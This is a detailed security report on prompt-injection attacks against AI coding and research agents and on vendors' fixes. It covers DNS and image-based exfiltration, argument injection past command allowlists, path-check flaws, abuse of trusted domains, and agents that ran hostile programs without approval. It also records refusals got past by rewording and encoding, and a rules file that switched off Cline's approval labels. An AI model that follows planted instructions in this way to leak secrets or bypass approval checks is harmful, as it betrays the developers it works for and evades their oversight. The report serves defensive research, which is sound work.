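These commands can still carry data out through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses. When a computer looks up a name it hasn't seen before, the query reaches the server responsible for that domain, and whoever runs that server can record the full name. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data from any computer that looks up a name ending in that domain, if the first part of the name contains the data.

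In Rehberger's test, instructions planted in a source file led Claude to take a secret from a local file, make it the first part of a name in his domain and request a lookup of that name. The harness found the command on its list and ran it. Embrace the Red reports that he could extract environment variables in the same way. Developers often keep passwords and access tokens in these values, which the system passes to running programs.

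The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), attributes the flaw, CVE-2025-55284, to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". It rates the severity at 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on the integrity or availability of the machine. The commands that Anthropic had assumed were harmless could leak a secret to someone else, though they did not damage the developer's computer.

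Rehberger proposed taking the four commands off the list so that each would need approval. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.4.

### Amazon Q's file search

Amazon Q sorted commands into classes, including "readonly", "mutate" (for commands that change something) and "destructive". It ran read-only commands without asking for approval. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes how Rehberger noticed that ping ran without approval, searched the extension's code for "ping" and found the classes. He then reviewed every command marked read-only.

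One command classed as harmless was `find`, a standard program that searches folders for files. It normally prints the names of matching files and changes nothing. But it also has options that run another program on each match, for example to compress every old log file. Amazon Q checked only the command's name, so it ran `find` without asking for approval, whatever options followed.

The table follows three requests that a hijacked model could make: an ordinary search, a search that uses such an option, and a direct request for the attacker's program.

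| What the check sees | What the operating system does | What the fix changed |
|---|---|---|
| find, a read-only command | Searches the folders and prints the matching names | The developer now gets a prompt, although the search is harmless |
| find, a read-only command | Searches the folders and starts the attacker's program with the developer's privileges | The developer now gets a prompt before anything starts |
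| A program outside the read-only class | Nothing, until the developer agrees | No change, because this request already needed approval |

The first two rows have the same entry in the left-hand column, so no rule based on that column could have allowed one and blocked the other.

Rehberger put his instructions in a comment in a source file and asked Amazon Q to explain the file. Amazon Q opened the calculator without asking for approval. He then extended the attack to make the agent download a program that connected the machine to his control server. This took more work because the Claude model inside Amazon Q often refused to download files from unknown servers, even when he disguised the request. He eventually found a version it accepted. The model's refusals slowed down an experienced tester, but the harness let the command through when it could have blocked it outright.

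He suggested to AWS that Amazon Q ask for approval either whenever the model requested find or only when the request included one of the dangerous options. He concluded from the code changes that AWS had moved find to the "mutate" class, so that every find command now needs approval. AWS lists grep, which searches text, and echo, which prints it, among the commands that need confirmation starting with the same release, version 1.22.0 of the component behind its editor plugins. AWS did not issue a CVE for the flaw.

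Amazon Q also had the lookup flaw. It classed ping as read-only, and AWS names dig as another command that could leak data through DNS without confirmation. AWS began requiring confirmation for these commands in version 1.24.0, two minor versions after it had dealt with find. The second fix was necessary because the first had reclassified particular commands without changing the classification method.

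### Why the name of a command is not enough

The two flaws break the assumption behind these lists in different ways. The find command searches for files, but an option can make it start another program. A lookup does only what its name suggests, but the query itself contains the leaked data.

The label "read-only" makes it especially easy to miss commands that send data off the machine, because it describes only what a command does to the local disk. Classes such as "mutate" and "destructive" also rank commands by how much damage they can do there, and a lookup does none. To catch it, a vendor would have to check separately whether each command sends anything off the machine. Reading a file is also harmless by itself, but a lookup that follows can leak what was read.

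Trail of Bits found the first problem, which it calls argument injection, in three popular agents that it could not name because disclosure was still under way. One of the three had a broad list of approved commands, including one that runs a project's tests. That command has an option to run the tests through another program. The researchers used this option to start a shell and download code, although the agent would have asked for approval before running either the shell or the download tool directly.

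Most of the harnesses that Trail of Bits examined started programs directly instead of passing the text to a shell, so an attacker could not append a second command with a special character. This does not prevent argument injection, which uses a single approved command.

Trail of Bits required each attack to work with a single prompt, which the researchers typed in themselves. It says the same text works from a code comment or a repository, but gives no success rates for either. The analysis is good evidence that the approval check fails in several products, but weaker evidence of how often a model would follow such instructions when they appear in a file.

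### The same mistake with folder names

Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server is meant to give a model access to files only inside folders the user has chosen. Before each operation, the server checked whether the requested path, compared as plain text, began with the path of an allowed folder. If the user had allowed a folder called "project", the server would therefore also open a neighbouring folder called "project-passwords".

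Like the check on commands, this check relied on a name, in this case to determine where a file was. A correct test would compare whole folder names, so that "project" matches only itself and whatever is inside it. Willison notes that Rehberger and Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found the error independently. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) gives it a score of 7.3 and lists version 2025.7.1 as the fix.

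By itself, the flaw gave access only to folders whose names started the same way as the allowed folder's, which most users may not have had. Beber's *EscapeRoute* shows how a second flaw removed that limit. The server raised an error if a symbolic link led out of the allowed folder, but the code that handled the error assumed that the file didn't exist yet. It checked the folder containing the link instead of the link's destination, found that this folder was allowed, and let the operation go ahead.

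With both flaws, Beber could read and write files anywhere the server's privileges allowed. He used this access to run code by writing a file that macOS runs when a user logs in. His demonstration assumed an attacker who could already create folders and links on the machine, which is much more access than an attack through planted text requires.

During the test, the server let Claude open the neighbouring folder. Claude then checked the list of allowed folders, found that this one was missing and wrote that this might be a security vulnerability.

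PT Security's *PT-2025-31848* (2025) describes the same kind of error in Claude Code, where a prefix test was supposed to keep the agent inside its working folder.

### Shortening or reclassifying the list

Whether a command is removed from the list of those that run without approval or moved to a stricter class, the developer gets a prompt before it runs. The fix is quick and works regardless of what the model has been told. For the lookup commands, it also causes little disruption, since few coding tasks depend on frequent DNS queries.

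Requiring approval is more disruptive for find, grep and echo. Trail of Bits explains that agents rely on standard programs like these because they are fast and well tested, and because rewriting them would be a lot of work. An agent that has to ask before each search produces many more approval prompts, nearly all for harmless requests. This brings back the approval fatigue that the list of pre-approved commands was supposed to reduce.

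The vendor of the test-running agent in Trail of Bits' analysis could have removed the test command from the list of commands that run without approval. But an agent improves its code by running tests repeatedly, so the developer would have had to approve nearly every round. The vendor would also have needed to know that the command was dangerous. Public catalogues list hundreds of ordinary programs that attackers can use to run code or write files. Trail of Bits advises vendors that keep such lists to cut them drastically and compare them regularly with these catalogues, but still calls the approach "fundamentally a losing battle".

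Users can also undo the repair. When Claude Code asks about a shell command, the developer can often choose not to be asked again, and according to Anthropic's documentation, this choice is permanent for that command in that project. A developer tired of prompts may gradually rebuild the list of automatically approved commands that the vendor has just shortened. Claude Code now limits this by offering the option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow, according to Anthropic's guide to permission prompts. The prompt may offer only a one-time approval for a find command with an action such as deleting files, or for a command that runs another command.

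### Checking the arguments

Rehberger's other suggested fix for AWS was to keep `find` on the list and ask for approval only when a dangerous option appears. This would treat the first two rows of the table above differently, and developers would not have to approve every ordinary search. Vendors have found this approach hard to implement well.

One of the agents that Trail of Bits tested already worked this way. It had a short list of approved commands, filtered out the well-known options for starting programs, and asked before creating a file. The researchers found two commands on the list whose arguments the agent didn't restrict. One could write its output to a file, and the other could pass a file to a second program. Running them in that order created a file and then executed it, with no prompt at either step.

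Claude Code had filters of this kind as well. RyotaK (2026), in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways*, reports that it approved a set of read-only commands by default and blocked certain patterns in their arguments. RyotaK, an engineer at GMO Flatt Security, found eight ways past the filters, each of which ran commands of his choice without approval. They fall into a few groups:

- Some dangerous options were simply missing from the filter.
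- One program accepts shortened forms of its options, and the filter recognized only the full form.
- One program has a small language of its own for editing text, and that language includes an instruction to run a command.
- In other cases, the filter and the program disagreed about which word was an option's value and which was the command to run.
- The shell replaced parts of the text after the filter had approved it, so the program received something different from what the filter had read.

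A longer list of forbidden patterns would have closed the first gap. The last two are more fundamental, because the harness has to predict exactly how another program will interpret text, and those programs were not designed to be checked this way. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the resulting vulnerability a score of 8.7, compared with 7.1 for the lookup leak.

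Anthropic responded in version 1.0.93 by replacing the blocklist with an allowlist, which RyotaK recommends for any feature of this sort. If the author of a blocklist forgets a dangerous option, commands using it can run without approval. An allowlist approves only the forms it includes, so an overlooked option usually just triggers a prompt. Some of the original risk remains because the harness and the program can still parse a recognized argument differently.

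A stricter version gives the model no direct access to the command line. The harness offers a function for each task, such as searching for files, and builds the command itself from values the model fills in. Trail of Bits calls this the facade pattern and considers it significantly better than a list of safe commands, though less safe than a sandbox. Its researchers also got around this protection in the third agent they analyzed, which placed the model's search term directly in the command. They supplied a term that looked like an option, and the search program treated it as one and ran their file.

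That mistake is easier to fix than most of the others. Many programs accept a marker that means no more options will follow. If the harness puts this marker before the model's text, the program reads the text as a search term. The marker does not stop secrets from leaking through lookups, because there the secret is in the name being looked up, where the program expects ordinary text.

### Letting the model decide what is safe

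Cline's harness required the model to label each command it requested as needing the user's approval or not, rather than using a list of safe commands. Under the default settings, the harness ran any command the model had labelled as safe.

Because the model had written the whole command, this check could consider the arguments, which a list of command names ignores. Cline's instructions also told the model to require approval for network operations. In August 2025, the AI security company Mindgard found that a comment in a source file could still lead Cline to put the first line of a file of secrets into a domain name and run ping on it without an approval prompt. Mindgard published the finding that November in *From Prompt to Pwn* (2025). This flaw was separate from the leak through images in Cline's chat window that Embrace The Red's *Cline* reports.

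The model then wrote that the command had failed because the domain did not exist. But the DNS lookup had already sent the key to the server responsible for the domain, where the attacker could read it. A developer who glanced at the output would have seen only what looked like a mistyped address.

In Cline, the model that decides whether a command is safe also receives the planted text. Mindgard showed the problem more directly with a second flaw. When its researchers asked Cline to download and run a file, the model correctly required approval. They then added a rules file to the project that told the model to mark every command as not needing approval, and repeated the request. This time Cline ran the command without approval. Only the rules file had changed, so an attacker who supplies a project could switch off the check by including a file like this one.

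Even a careful check would have missed the third attack, because the script was still harmless when the model approved it. The command waited two minutes before running the script, and in the meantime Cline analysed another file, whose instructions changed the script. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It also affects fixed lists, because checking a command doesn't show what a file will contain when the command runs.

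Mindgard tested the attacks with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and one that Cline then offered as Sonic. None of the attacks worked when Mindgard retried them on version 3.35.0 in October 2025. For the lookup, Cline flagged the injection attempt and did not follow it. Mindgard did not examine the changes closely and warns that variations might still succeed. That caution seems right, because a refusal in one test shows only how the model responded to that text, whereas the approval prompt that AWS added to Amazon Q appears however the attacker words the instructions.

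### Confining the process

All of these repairs depend on predicting what a command will do. A wrong prediction matters less in a sandbox, which limits what the command can do. Trail of Bits recommends sandboxing as the main control and the other measures as substitutes or additions.

Claude Code later gained a sandbox of this kind. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes how the operating system restricts the files and network that shell commands can reach. InfoQ (2026) adds that commands can write inside the workspace but have no network access by default, and that Anthropic measured 84% fewer permission prompts. This reduction makes sandboxing attractive to vendors, since shortening the list of commands that run without approval increases the number of prompts.

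In such a sandbox, the search command in Amazon Q could still have started the attacker's program, but the program could not have contacted a control server or changed files elsewhere on the disk. In Cline, the model's wrong label would have mattered much less, because a blocked lookup cannot leak a key. The list of safe commands could then serve its original purpose of saving the developer time.

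Inside the boundary, a program that can write to the workspace can still alter the project's code or, unless something else protects them, the settings files kept there. The isolation Anthropic describes applies to the shell tool, so a tool that runs separately, as an MCP server can, still needs its own correct path check.

Sandboxes also take effort to run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. Installing a package or calling an outside service needs a network connection, and each exception a developer adds for this goes on a list of allowed destinations, similar to the list of allowed commands.

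The network boundary has to include DNS as well. Many systems treat DNS lookups as background traffic and allow them even when blocking everything else. Hackread's *Researchers Find Data Leak Risk in AWS Bedrock AI Code Interpreter* reports that a cloud sandbox built to isolate code run by AI systems could leak data through DNS queries. A sandbox with this gap would stop an attacker's program from opening an ordinary connection, but it would not have stopped the leak Rehberger found in Claude Code.

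## Data leaks through images, diagrams and trusted web domains

Closing the DNS gap would still leave a coding agent with another way to leak secrets: the window that displays its answers. Most chat windows format the model's replies with Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists, links and images. To include an image, the model writes its web address, and the window downloads the picture from there. An attacker can use the download to carry data out:

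1. The developer gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent opens a file or web page that contains planted instructions.
2. The model follows them and reads something private, such as a file of passwords. This step is unnecessary if the private data is already in the conversation.
3. The model writes a reply that includes an image. The image's address is on the attacker's server, with the private data added at the end.
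4. The chat window requests the image from that address.
5. The attacker finds the data in the server's log.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses people request, so the attacker needs no special equipment. The user may not notice anything. Willison (2023), in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, describes Roman Samoilenko's early form of the attack, which used a one-pixel image.

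The safeguards covered so far don't apply because the display makes the request in step 4. The model has only written text, so the developer has no command to approve. A container, a common kind of sandbox, doesn't help either, because the developer reads the reply outside it, in a window with its own internet connection.

When an agent's reply includes an image, the model writes the image's address after reading both the developer's secrets and the attacker's instructions. Ordinary web pages also load images from other servers, but the person who wrote the page doesn't know the reader's passwords.

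### How the leak differed between products

Cline had the simplest version of this flaw. According to Embrace The Red, its chat window loaded images from any domain, and it could read a local file of secrets without approval. Rehberger asked it to explain a document that contained planted instructions. Cline read the secrets file and displayed an image from an outside server, which sent the secret to that server. Auto-approved reading made the flaw worse because an attacker could also have Cline read other files on the machine. Without auto-approval, the developer would have had to approve each file, but a password already in the conversation could still have leaked.

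Two more safeguards failed in OpenHands. Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* describes how Rehberger stole a GitHub access token from the container where the agent worked. The model at first refused to send the token to an unknown server, but he reworded the instructions until it complied. OpenHands also masked the token in its output, but only in its normal form, so he had the agent encode the token first and send his server a version anyone could decode. Masking can keep a token from appearing on screen by accident, but it's a poor defence against an attacker, who can choose any encoding the filter doesn't recognize.

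Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* reports that a web page Rehberger had built for an older demonstration "happened to just work" on Amp, which sent out earlier parts of the conversation. In a second version, a comment in a source file made Amp search the project's secrets file before displaying the image. The attack depends little on the product, so an attacker can reuse it wherever a chat window loads outside images.

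Windsurf leaked developers' secrets in two ways. It loaded images, and it had a tool that read web pages without approval, so a hijacked model could put a secret into a web address and request that page. Rehberger describes both routes in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, and Adversa AI's *Windsurf Agent Security Risks* also lists them. Blocking images would have stopped only the first route, but an approval prompt could have stopped the second because it involved a tool call. Devin and Jules also had several such routes.

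The AI security company HiddenLayer (2025) independently found that instructions in a project's README, the file that introduces the project, could make Windsurf send out a secret in a web request. This worked even with automatic execution turned off, when a developer would have had good reason to expect to be asked for approval.

Cursor leaked data through diagrams. The editor could draw them from Mermaid, a notation that describes diagrams in text, and a Mermaid diagram can contain an image. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* explains that Cursor loaded such images from outside servers without asking. In one demonstration Rehberger obtained an API key, a password that programs use, from a configuration file, and in another he obtained the notes Cursor had stored about the developer. In some other image attacks, the user can see a large amount of data going into the reply, but Cursor showed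 only the finished diagram. Cursor fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-54132, in version 1.3.

A vendor that filters images out of replies can therefore still miss a second feature that loads them. Microsoft had a similar problem with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could display small web pages inside the chat. Microsoft removed ordinary images from these pages, but according to Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a page could still request a background picture or a font. In one test, a user opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting. Copilot then searched for an email containing a code and sent the email's contents out in the web address of a font. Microsoft fixed this in March 2026.

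Some people use agents through another company's messaging app, such as Telegram or Slack, which fetches links to preview them. PromptArmor, a company that tests AI products for security flaws, found that these previews can leak data as soon as the agent's message arrives. Without a preview, the data would normally leak only if the user clicked the link.

### Trusted domains that anyone can use

Vendors can limit these leaks by loading images only from trusted domains, but they then have to decide which domains to trust. OpenAI had built such a check, called url_safe, into ChatGPT. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* describes how the check accepted any address under windows.net, which Microsoft uses for cloud services. Anyone can open a storage account there, get an address under that domain and read a log of the requests sent to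 it.

Rehberger opened such an account and had ChatGPT display an image from it whose address contained the user's recent conversations. ChatGPT didn't have to search for them because OpenAI had placed a record of past chats in the system prompt. He also found a second trusted domain, apache.org, where he could inspect the server's logs. To get around a list like this, an attacker needs a domain on it that accepts data in an ordinary web request and lets an outsider see what arrived.

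Codex had the same weakness in a list meant for software downloads. The cloud agent has no internet access by default while it works, but a user can turn access on and choose a preset called Common Dependencies. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* reports that this preset contained 71 domains, including azure.com. Anyone can rent a server from Microsoft's Azure cloud and give it a name ending in azure.com, so Rehberger put his control server there. He then took over Codex's machine through a planted GitHub issue, as he had with Devin. The attack used no image and had worse consequences than a data leak.

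OpenAI's *Agent internet access* still lists azure.com in the preset, and PromptArmor reports that demonstrated ways of getting data out through the preset still work. OpenAI also lets users restrict Codex to web requests that normally only fetch information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but data can still leave inside a web address, because fetching an image is also permitted.

Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, records later cases in which other products trusted an unsafe address:

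| Product | Trusted address | How an attacker could receive data there |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, an agent for business software | A Salesforce domain that had expired | Register the domain |
| Google Antigravity, a code editor | webhook.site | Use the site's normal service, which records incoming requests for anyone |
| Superhuman, an email app | docs.google.com | Create a Google Form, which stores data sent in an address |
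| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks | Anthropic's own API domain | Have the agent upload files to the attacker's Anthropic account |

Most of these domains belonged to reputable companies, and in the Claude case the vendor had listed its own. But a reputable owner doesn't make a domain safe if the owner lets strangers receive data there. A trusted site can also forward a request to another address. The Hacker News (2025) reports that bing.com was a trusted domain in ChatGPT, although Bing's advertising links could disguise a hostile address.

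### GitHub Copilot's faulty address check

The GitHub researcher who assessed Copilot's VS Code extension found a flaw in how addresses were checked against a list of trusted domains, though the list itself was sound. Copilot's tool for fetching web pages could visit trusted sites, including GitHub's and Microsoft's, without asking the user. According to GitHub, VS Code matched the text of an address against a pattern instead of first extracting the server's name. An address on an untrusted server therefore passed if ".github.com" appeared later in it as part of a page's name. Anthropic's Filesystem server had a similar flaw because it compared folder paths as plain text.

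The researcher planted instructions in a GitHub issue, then asked Copilot about that issue. Copilot, running GPT-4o, read the user's GitHub token from a local file and sent it to the researcher's server without asking for approval. The researcher then found that data could also leak through a built-in browser, which was meant for testing websites on the developer's own machine but opened outside sites without asking.

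Correct parsing would have fixed the first flaw, but VS Code's developers stopped using the list of trusted domains for the fetch tool entirely, because they had created it to protect a different feature. Both tools now ask before opening an address they haven't seen before. This also addresses the previous cases, since a stranger's storage account on a well-known domain would trigger a prompt too.

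### What each defence costs the user

Blocking images from unknown domains has little effect on a coding agent's user, because most of what the agent produces is text and code. The user loses some legitimate pictures, such as a diagram from a project's online documentation. A chat window built with web technology can block these images with a Content-Security-Policy, a set of rules telling the browser where a page may load things from. The browser enforces these rules whatever the model has written. The rules have to cover fonts and backgrounds as well as images. Microsoft's rules for 365 Copilot differed between the sites that hosted it, and Rehberger found them often too permissive.

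Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack that used GitHub's own infrastructure to get private source code past the site's rules. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* explains that the attack used Camo, GitHub's service for displaying outside images. The attacker prepared a separate Camo address for each character, and the images that Copilot displayed spelled out the secret. A list that trusted only the vendor's own service was still too broad, and GitHub eventually disabled all images in Copilot Chat on its website.

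Asking the user before loading an image keeps images available but interrupts the user. Rehberger recommends a pop-up that shows the full address, for links as well as images. The user then has to notice a password in the long string at the end of the address, which is difficult if the attacker has encoded it. Frequent warnings also cause approval fatigue, so a pop-up is probably most useful where unfamiliar addresses are rare.

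Rehberger advises Codex users to narrow the list to exact hosts, which would exclude rented servers under azure.com. This takes more work to set up. According to OpenAI's documentation, finding the right domains can take trial and error, and installations may fail until the developer has found them. Listing exact hosts also doesn't always prevent leaks. Superhuman's list named one exact host, docs.google.com, but anyone could send data to a form on that host.

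OpenAI has since moved from trusting domains to trusting complete addresses. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if a crawler has already recorded it on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address that the model has just made up to hold someone's password won't be in the record, even if it is on a respectable domain. For an unknown address, OpenAI either has the agent look for another source or warns the user. This mainly inconveniences people who need new or unlisted pages.

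This still allows data to leak slowly. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that an attacker can publish one address for each letter and have the model visit them in the order that spells out the data, much as the Camo attack did. Rehberger suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session, which would make this harder. Claude's web tool had a related problem because it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison reports that Ayush Paul used a site of nested links to extract a user's name, home city and employer, one letter at a time. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. These leaks are much smaller than a whole file, but they could still expose an access token, which is also short.

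Limiting what the agent can read disrupts daily work the most, because a coding agent reads files constantly and the developer would have to approve many of them. The limit also has to cover every way of reading. By default, Antigravity blocked its agent from opening files that a project excluded from shared code, which usually include the secrets file. In a test that Willison describes, the model read the file with a shell command after its file tools were blocked. Willison suggests giving agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. The developer has to maintain separate accounts, and the agent can't work directly on live systems, but a stolen key can do only limited damage.

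For most coding agents, turning off remote images is the best first step, because it closes this route completely and few developers need them. Web access is harder to give up, so the stricter address checks are worth the inconvenience.

### Why the leak kept returning

Vendors had known about the image leak for more than two years before the Month of AI Bugs. Rehberger reported it to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May with a Content-Security-Policy. Fixes in Claude, Google's Bard and other products followed. GitHub blocked images from untrusted domains in Copilot Chat in 2024. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* lists earlier cases in Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM.

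Willison suggested in August 2025 that fixing most of the flaws vendors had left open would make the products much less useful, and concluded that some of these systems were "simply insecure as designed". That explanation fits agents such as Devin and Jules, which had broad internet access to do their work. It doesn't explain the image leak, which several vendors had fixed without making their products much less useful.

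A better explanation is that each fix protects only one interface. When OpenAI first added url_safe in December 2023, it covered ChatGPT's website but not its other apps. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the iOS app was one of the apps that remained vulnerable. Every new coding extension adds another chat window, and the security firm VerSprite found the same leak in two smaller extensions. Its *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* reports that the leak in Continue was fixed, while its *Another Day, Another Leak* reports that the makers of CodeGPT took no action.

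Developers also overlook the risk when they add features that load outside content, as Cursor did with diagrams. Displaying a picture looks like formatting, so a security review that focuses on the agent's tools can easily miss it. Rehberger adds that some vendors rely too heavily on the model to refuse such attacks. The models behind Amp and OpenHands did refuse some of his attempts, which could make a product look safer in testing than it was.

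Google based its new editor, Antigravity, on code it had licensed from Windsurf for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger tested the editor in November 2025 and found that it had both of Windsurf's leak routes. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) showed the following June that Antigravity still displayed images in its chat and that an attacker could use them to leak data.

Even a company with a good defence may not use it everywhere. After OpenAI described its address check in January 2026, Rehberger warned that some OpenAI developers might not know about it. In July, MITRE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), an official vulnerability record, described the original image leak in OpenAI's Codex desktop app for macOS. The app fetched any remote image in a reply, and the image's address could contain API keys or source code. OpenAI fixed the leak by stopping the app from loading remote images from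 Markdown.

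## Agents that acted without asking for approval

Devin would have leaked secrets even if Cognition had blocked remote images, because it could also send secrets out through its shell or browser without approval. Rehberger had to find a gap in the approval systems of Copilot, Claude Code and Amazon Q. Devin, OpenHands, Jules and Manus had no approval step in his tests, because their makers had designed them to work while the user does something else.

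### Why nobody was there to approve

Google's *Changelog* (2025) describes how Jules carries out a task. When a developer assigns one, Jules starts a new virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from others. It then installs the software the project needs, changes the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request. By late May 2025, a user could start 60 tasks a day and run five at once. From June, users could also start a task by adding a "jules" label to a GitHub issue. Devin can take tasks from Slack messages.

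A developer with five tasks running can't sensibly approve every command, so they review the work when the pull request arrives. They can still reject a bad change to the project, but by then the agent has already had access to any passwords it could read while it worked. VS Code's "keep" and "undo" buttons also came too late, though the developer was more likely to be watching the editor.

Jules writes a plan before it starts, but in Embrace the Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*, Rehberger reports that the plan was approved automatically. In one of his tests, which used an issue with hidden instructions, the expanded steps of the plan showed the extra code and commands that Jules was about to add. Someone who read those steps could have stopped the task. In August 2025 Google added an interactive plan, in which Jules asks questions and refines the plan with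 the user, but the user has to choose it when starting a task. A plan also can't show instructions on a page that the agent opens only later.

Agents on a developer's own computer rely on approval prompts for safety, while cloud agents rely mainly on running on a separate machine. Relying on separation is reasonable if the cloud machine holds nothing valuable, but it usually holds the project's source code and often the keys the agent needs to test that code.

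### Devin and the hostile program

Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes how the takeover happened. Rehberger gave Devin a GitHub issue that mentioned a support tool that could help with debugging. Devin went to the tool's page, which Rehberger controlled, and downloaded the hostile program. The program did not run at first because the file lacked execute permission, so Devin opened another terminal, added the permission and ran it successfully.

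A coding agent is useful largely because it keeps going when a command fails, and Devin treated the permission error as another bug to fix and tried again. The same persistence helped Rehberger when he had Devin send secrets through the shell. Devin's first requests failed, and it corrected them until the data arrived.

The outside page made the attack more reliable but wasn't essential, since Rehberger also saw Devin follow fairly complex instructions placed directly on GitHub. He ran a very similar attack in which a user asked Devin through Slack to research a website. A user who assigns a task that way may not be watching Devin's screen.

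Devin often stopped the hostile program soon after starting it, so Rehberger set up his server to send commands the moment a machine connected. An attacker could then steal secrets within milliseconds and install a backdoor, which means an agent that notices something odd and closes the program is usually too late.

### How Devin's secrets could leave

Cognition gave Devin a built-in store for secrets. Users enter their passwords and tokens there, and Devin receives them as environment variables, which any command it runs can read. Rehberger's second post on Devin used these stored secrets as its target. Embrace the Red describes five routes:

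| Route | What happened in the test | Did the data leave without a click? |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Devin sent its environment variables to an outside server | Yes |
| Browser | Devin opened a web address that contained the secrets | Yes |
| Web form | Devin pasted access tokens for Slack and the project tracker Jira into an outside website | Yes |
| Image in the chat | The chat window requested an image whose address contained the secrets | Yes |
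| Link in Slack | Devin posted a link that contained the secret in invisible characters | No, the user had to click |

OpenAI had already blocked the web form trick in Operator, its browser agent, after Rehberger reported it. The trick worked in Devin because of a GitHub issue with planted text.

Only the Slack route was partly blocked. Cognition had apparently turned off link previews for Devin's messages, so nothing leaked until someone clicked the link. When Rehberger clicked it, his browser sent the hidden characters along with the address. Requiring a click is a real improvement on the other four routes, although a user had little reason to distrust a link from their own agent.

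Devin sometimes declined to look for particular secrets, and it refused Rehberger's first attempts to misuse the port-opening tool he had found in its system prompt. He reworked the attack, and according to his slides, the new version worked consistently.

In that third demonstration, Devin started a small web server that offered the machine's files to any visitor, then used the tool to open the server's port to the internet. The tool returned a public address, which Devin passed to Rehberger through an image in the chat. Once Devin had sent that one short address, Rehberger could browse the files and collect whatever he wanted. Embrace the Red found no other restriction, such as a firewall rule limiting who could connect.

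Rehberger adds that an agent could misuse such a tool with no attacker involved, for instance because of a backdoor in the model, though he did not demonstrate this. A check on the tool call would also cover that case, but a filter for planted text would not.

### What the other cases add

#### OpenHands and Jules

Embrace the Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* describes how Rehberger took over OpenHands with text from his earlier demonstration against Claude Computer Use, a system in which Anthropic's model operates a desktop. He changed only the program to download. He asked OpenHands just to load a website, and the agent opened the page, downloaded the program and ran it.

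He also tried a version of ClickFix, a scam that uses a web page to persuade visitors to copy and run commands. OpenHands copied the commands into its terminal on the first attempt. Tricks that work on people can therefore work on agents with small changes, so an attacker may not need to study each agent separately.

Google's Jules had the same combination of weaknesses as Devin. According to Willison's summary of two posts from mid-August 2025, Jules could leak data through images in its chat and through a tool for reading websites, and its unrestricted outbound internet access let Rehberger take it over completely. Google, Cognition and OpenHands all built agents this way, which suggests a shared idea of what a cloud agent should be rather than one company's oversight.

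#### Manus

Manus was the most similar to Devin, because it also had a tool that opened ports without asking. It kept the editor server's password in a configuration file that the agent could read, so the password did not protect the server from an attacker who controlled the agent. Embrace the Red suggests allowing connections to an opened port only from addresses the user has set in advance. Users could still preview websites with the tool, and the protection would not depend on anyone reading an approval prompt.

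#### Deep research agents

Deep research agents can leak data without a shell, a browser or an open port. They search for ten minutes or more, then write a report, often drawing on a user's email or work documents. OpenAI let users connect their own MCP servers to ChatGPT's deep research agent only if each server offered exactly two tools, "search" and "fetch". This rule kept the agent away from tools that could delete or change data.

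However, a search query can still leak data, because its recipient can read whatever it contains. In Embrace the Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, Rehberger connected ChatGPT to Linear, which tracks software tasks, and to a server he had built to record every query. He planted instructions in Linear tickets and in his server's description of its tools. ChatGPT then sent his server confidential details from the tickets, and at one point combined a service and its credentials from several tickets into a single query. Claude Code's lookup commands had also leaked data through the requests they sent.

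Part of the result was accidental, because an old ticket from the Devin tests was still in Linear. ChatGPT started looking for a Slack tool to follow the ticket's instruction to post a message. Text planted for one agent can stay in a company's records and later affect another.

Such leaks can happen without an attacker in the conversation. *MosaicLeaks*, a 2026 benchmark of 1,001 research tasks, has agents combine private company documents with web searches. A second model sees only the agent's outside queries and tries to infer the private facts. Queries that look harmless individually can reveal a lot together, so a person approving them one at a time would find the leak hard to spot.

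The security company Radware found another leak in the same ChatGPT feature. Radware's *ShadowLeak* calls it a "service-side" attack, meaning the data leaked from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so a company that monitors only its own network would probably have seen nothing. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

#### Windsurf's MCP tools

Windsurf runs on the developer's own computer, but much like a cloud agent, it ran MCP tools without asking for approval. Embrace the Red's *Windsurf MCP Integration* reports that this applied to every tool from a newly added server, and that Windsurf had no setting to require approval. Rehberger installed a Slack server from Windsurf's store and asked the agent about a source file with a planted comment. The comment led the agent to copy a message from a private Slack channel into a public one.

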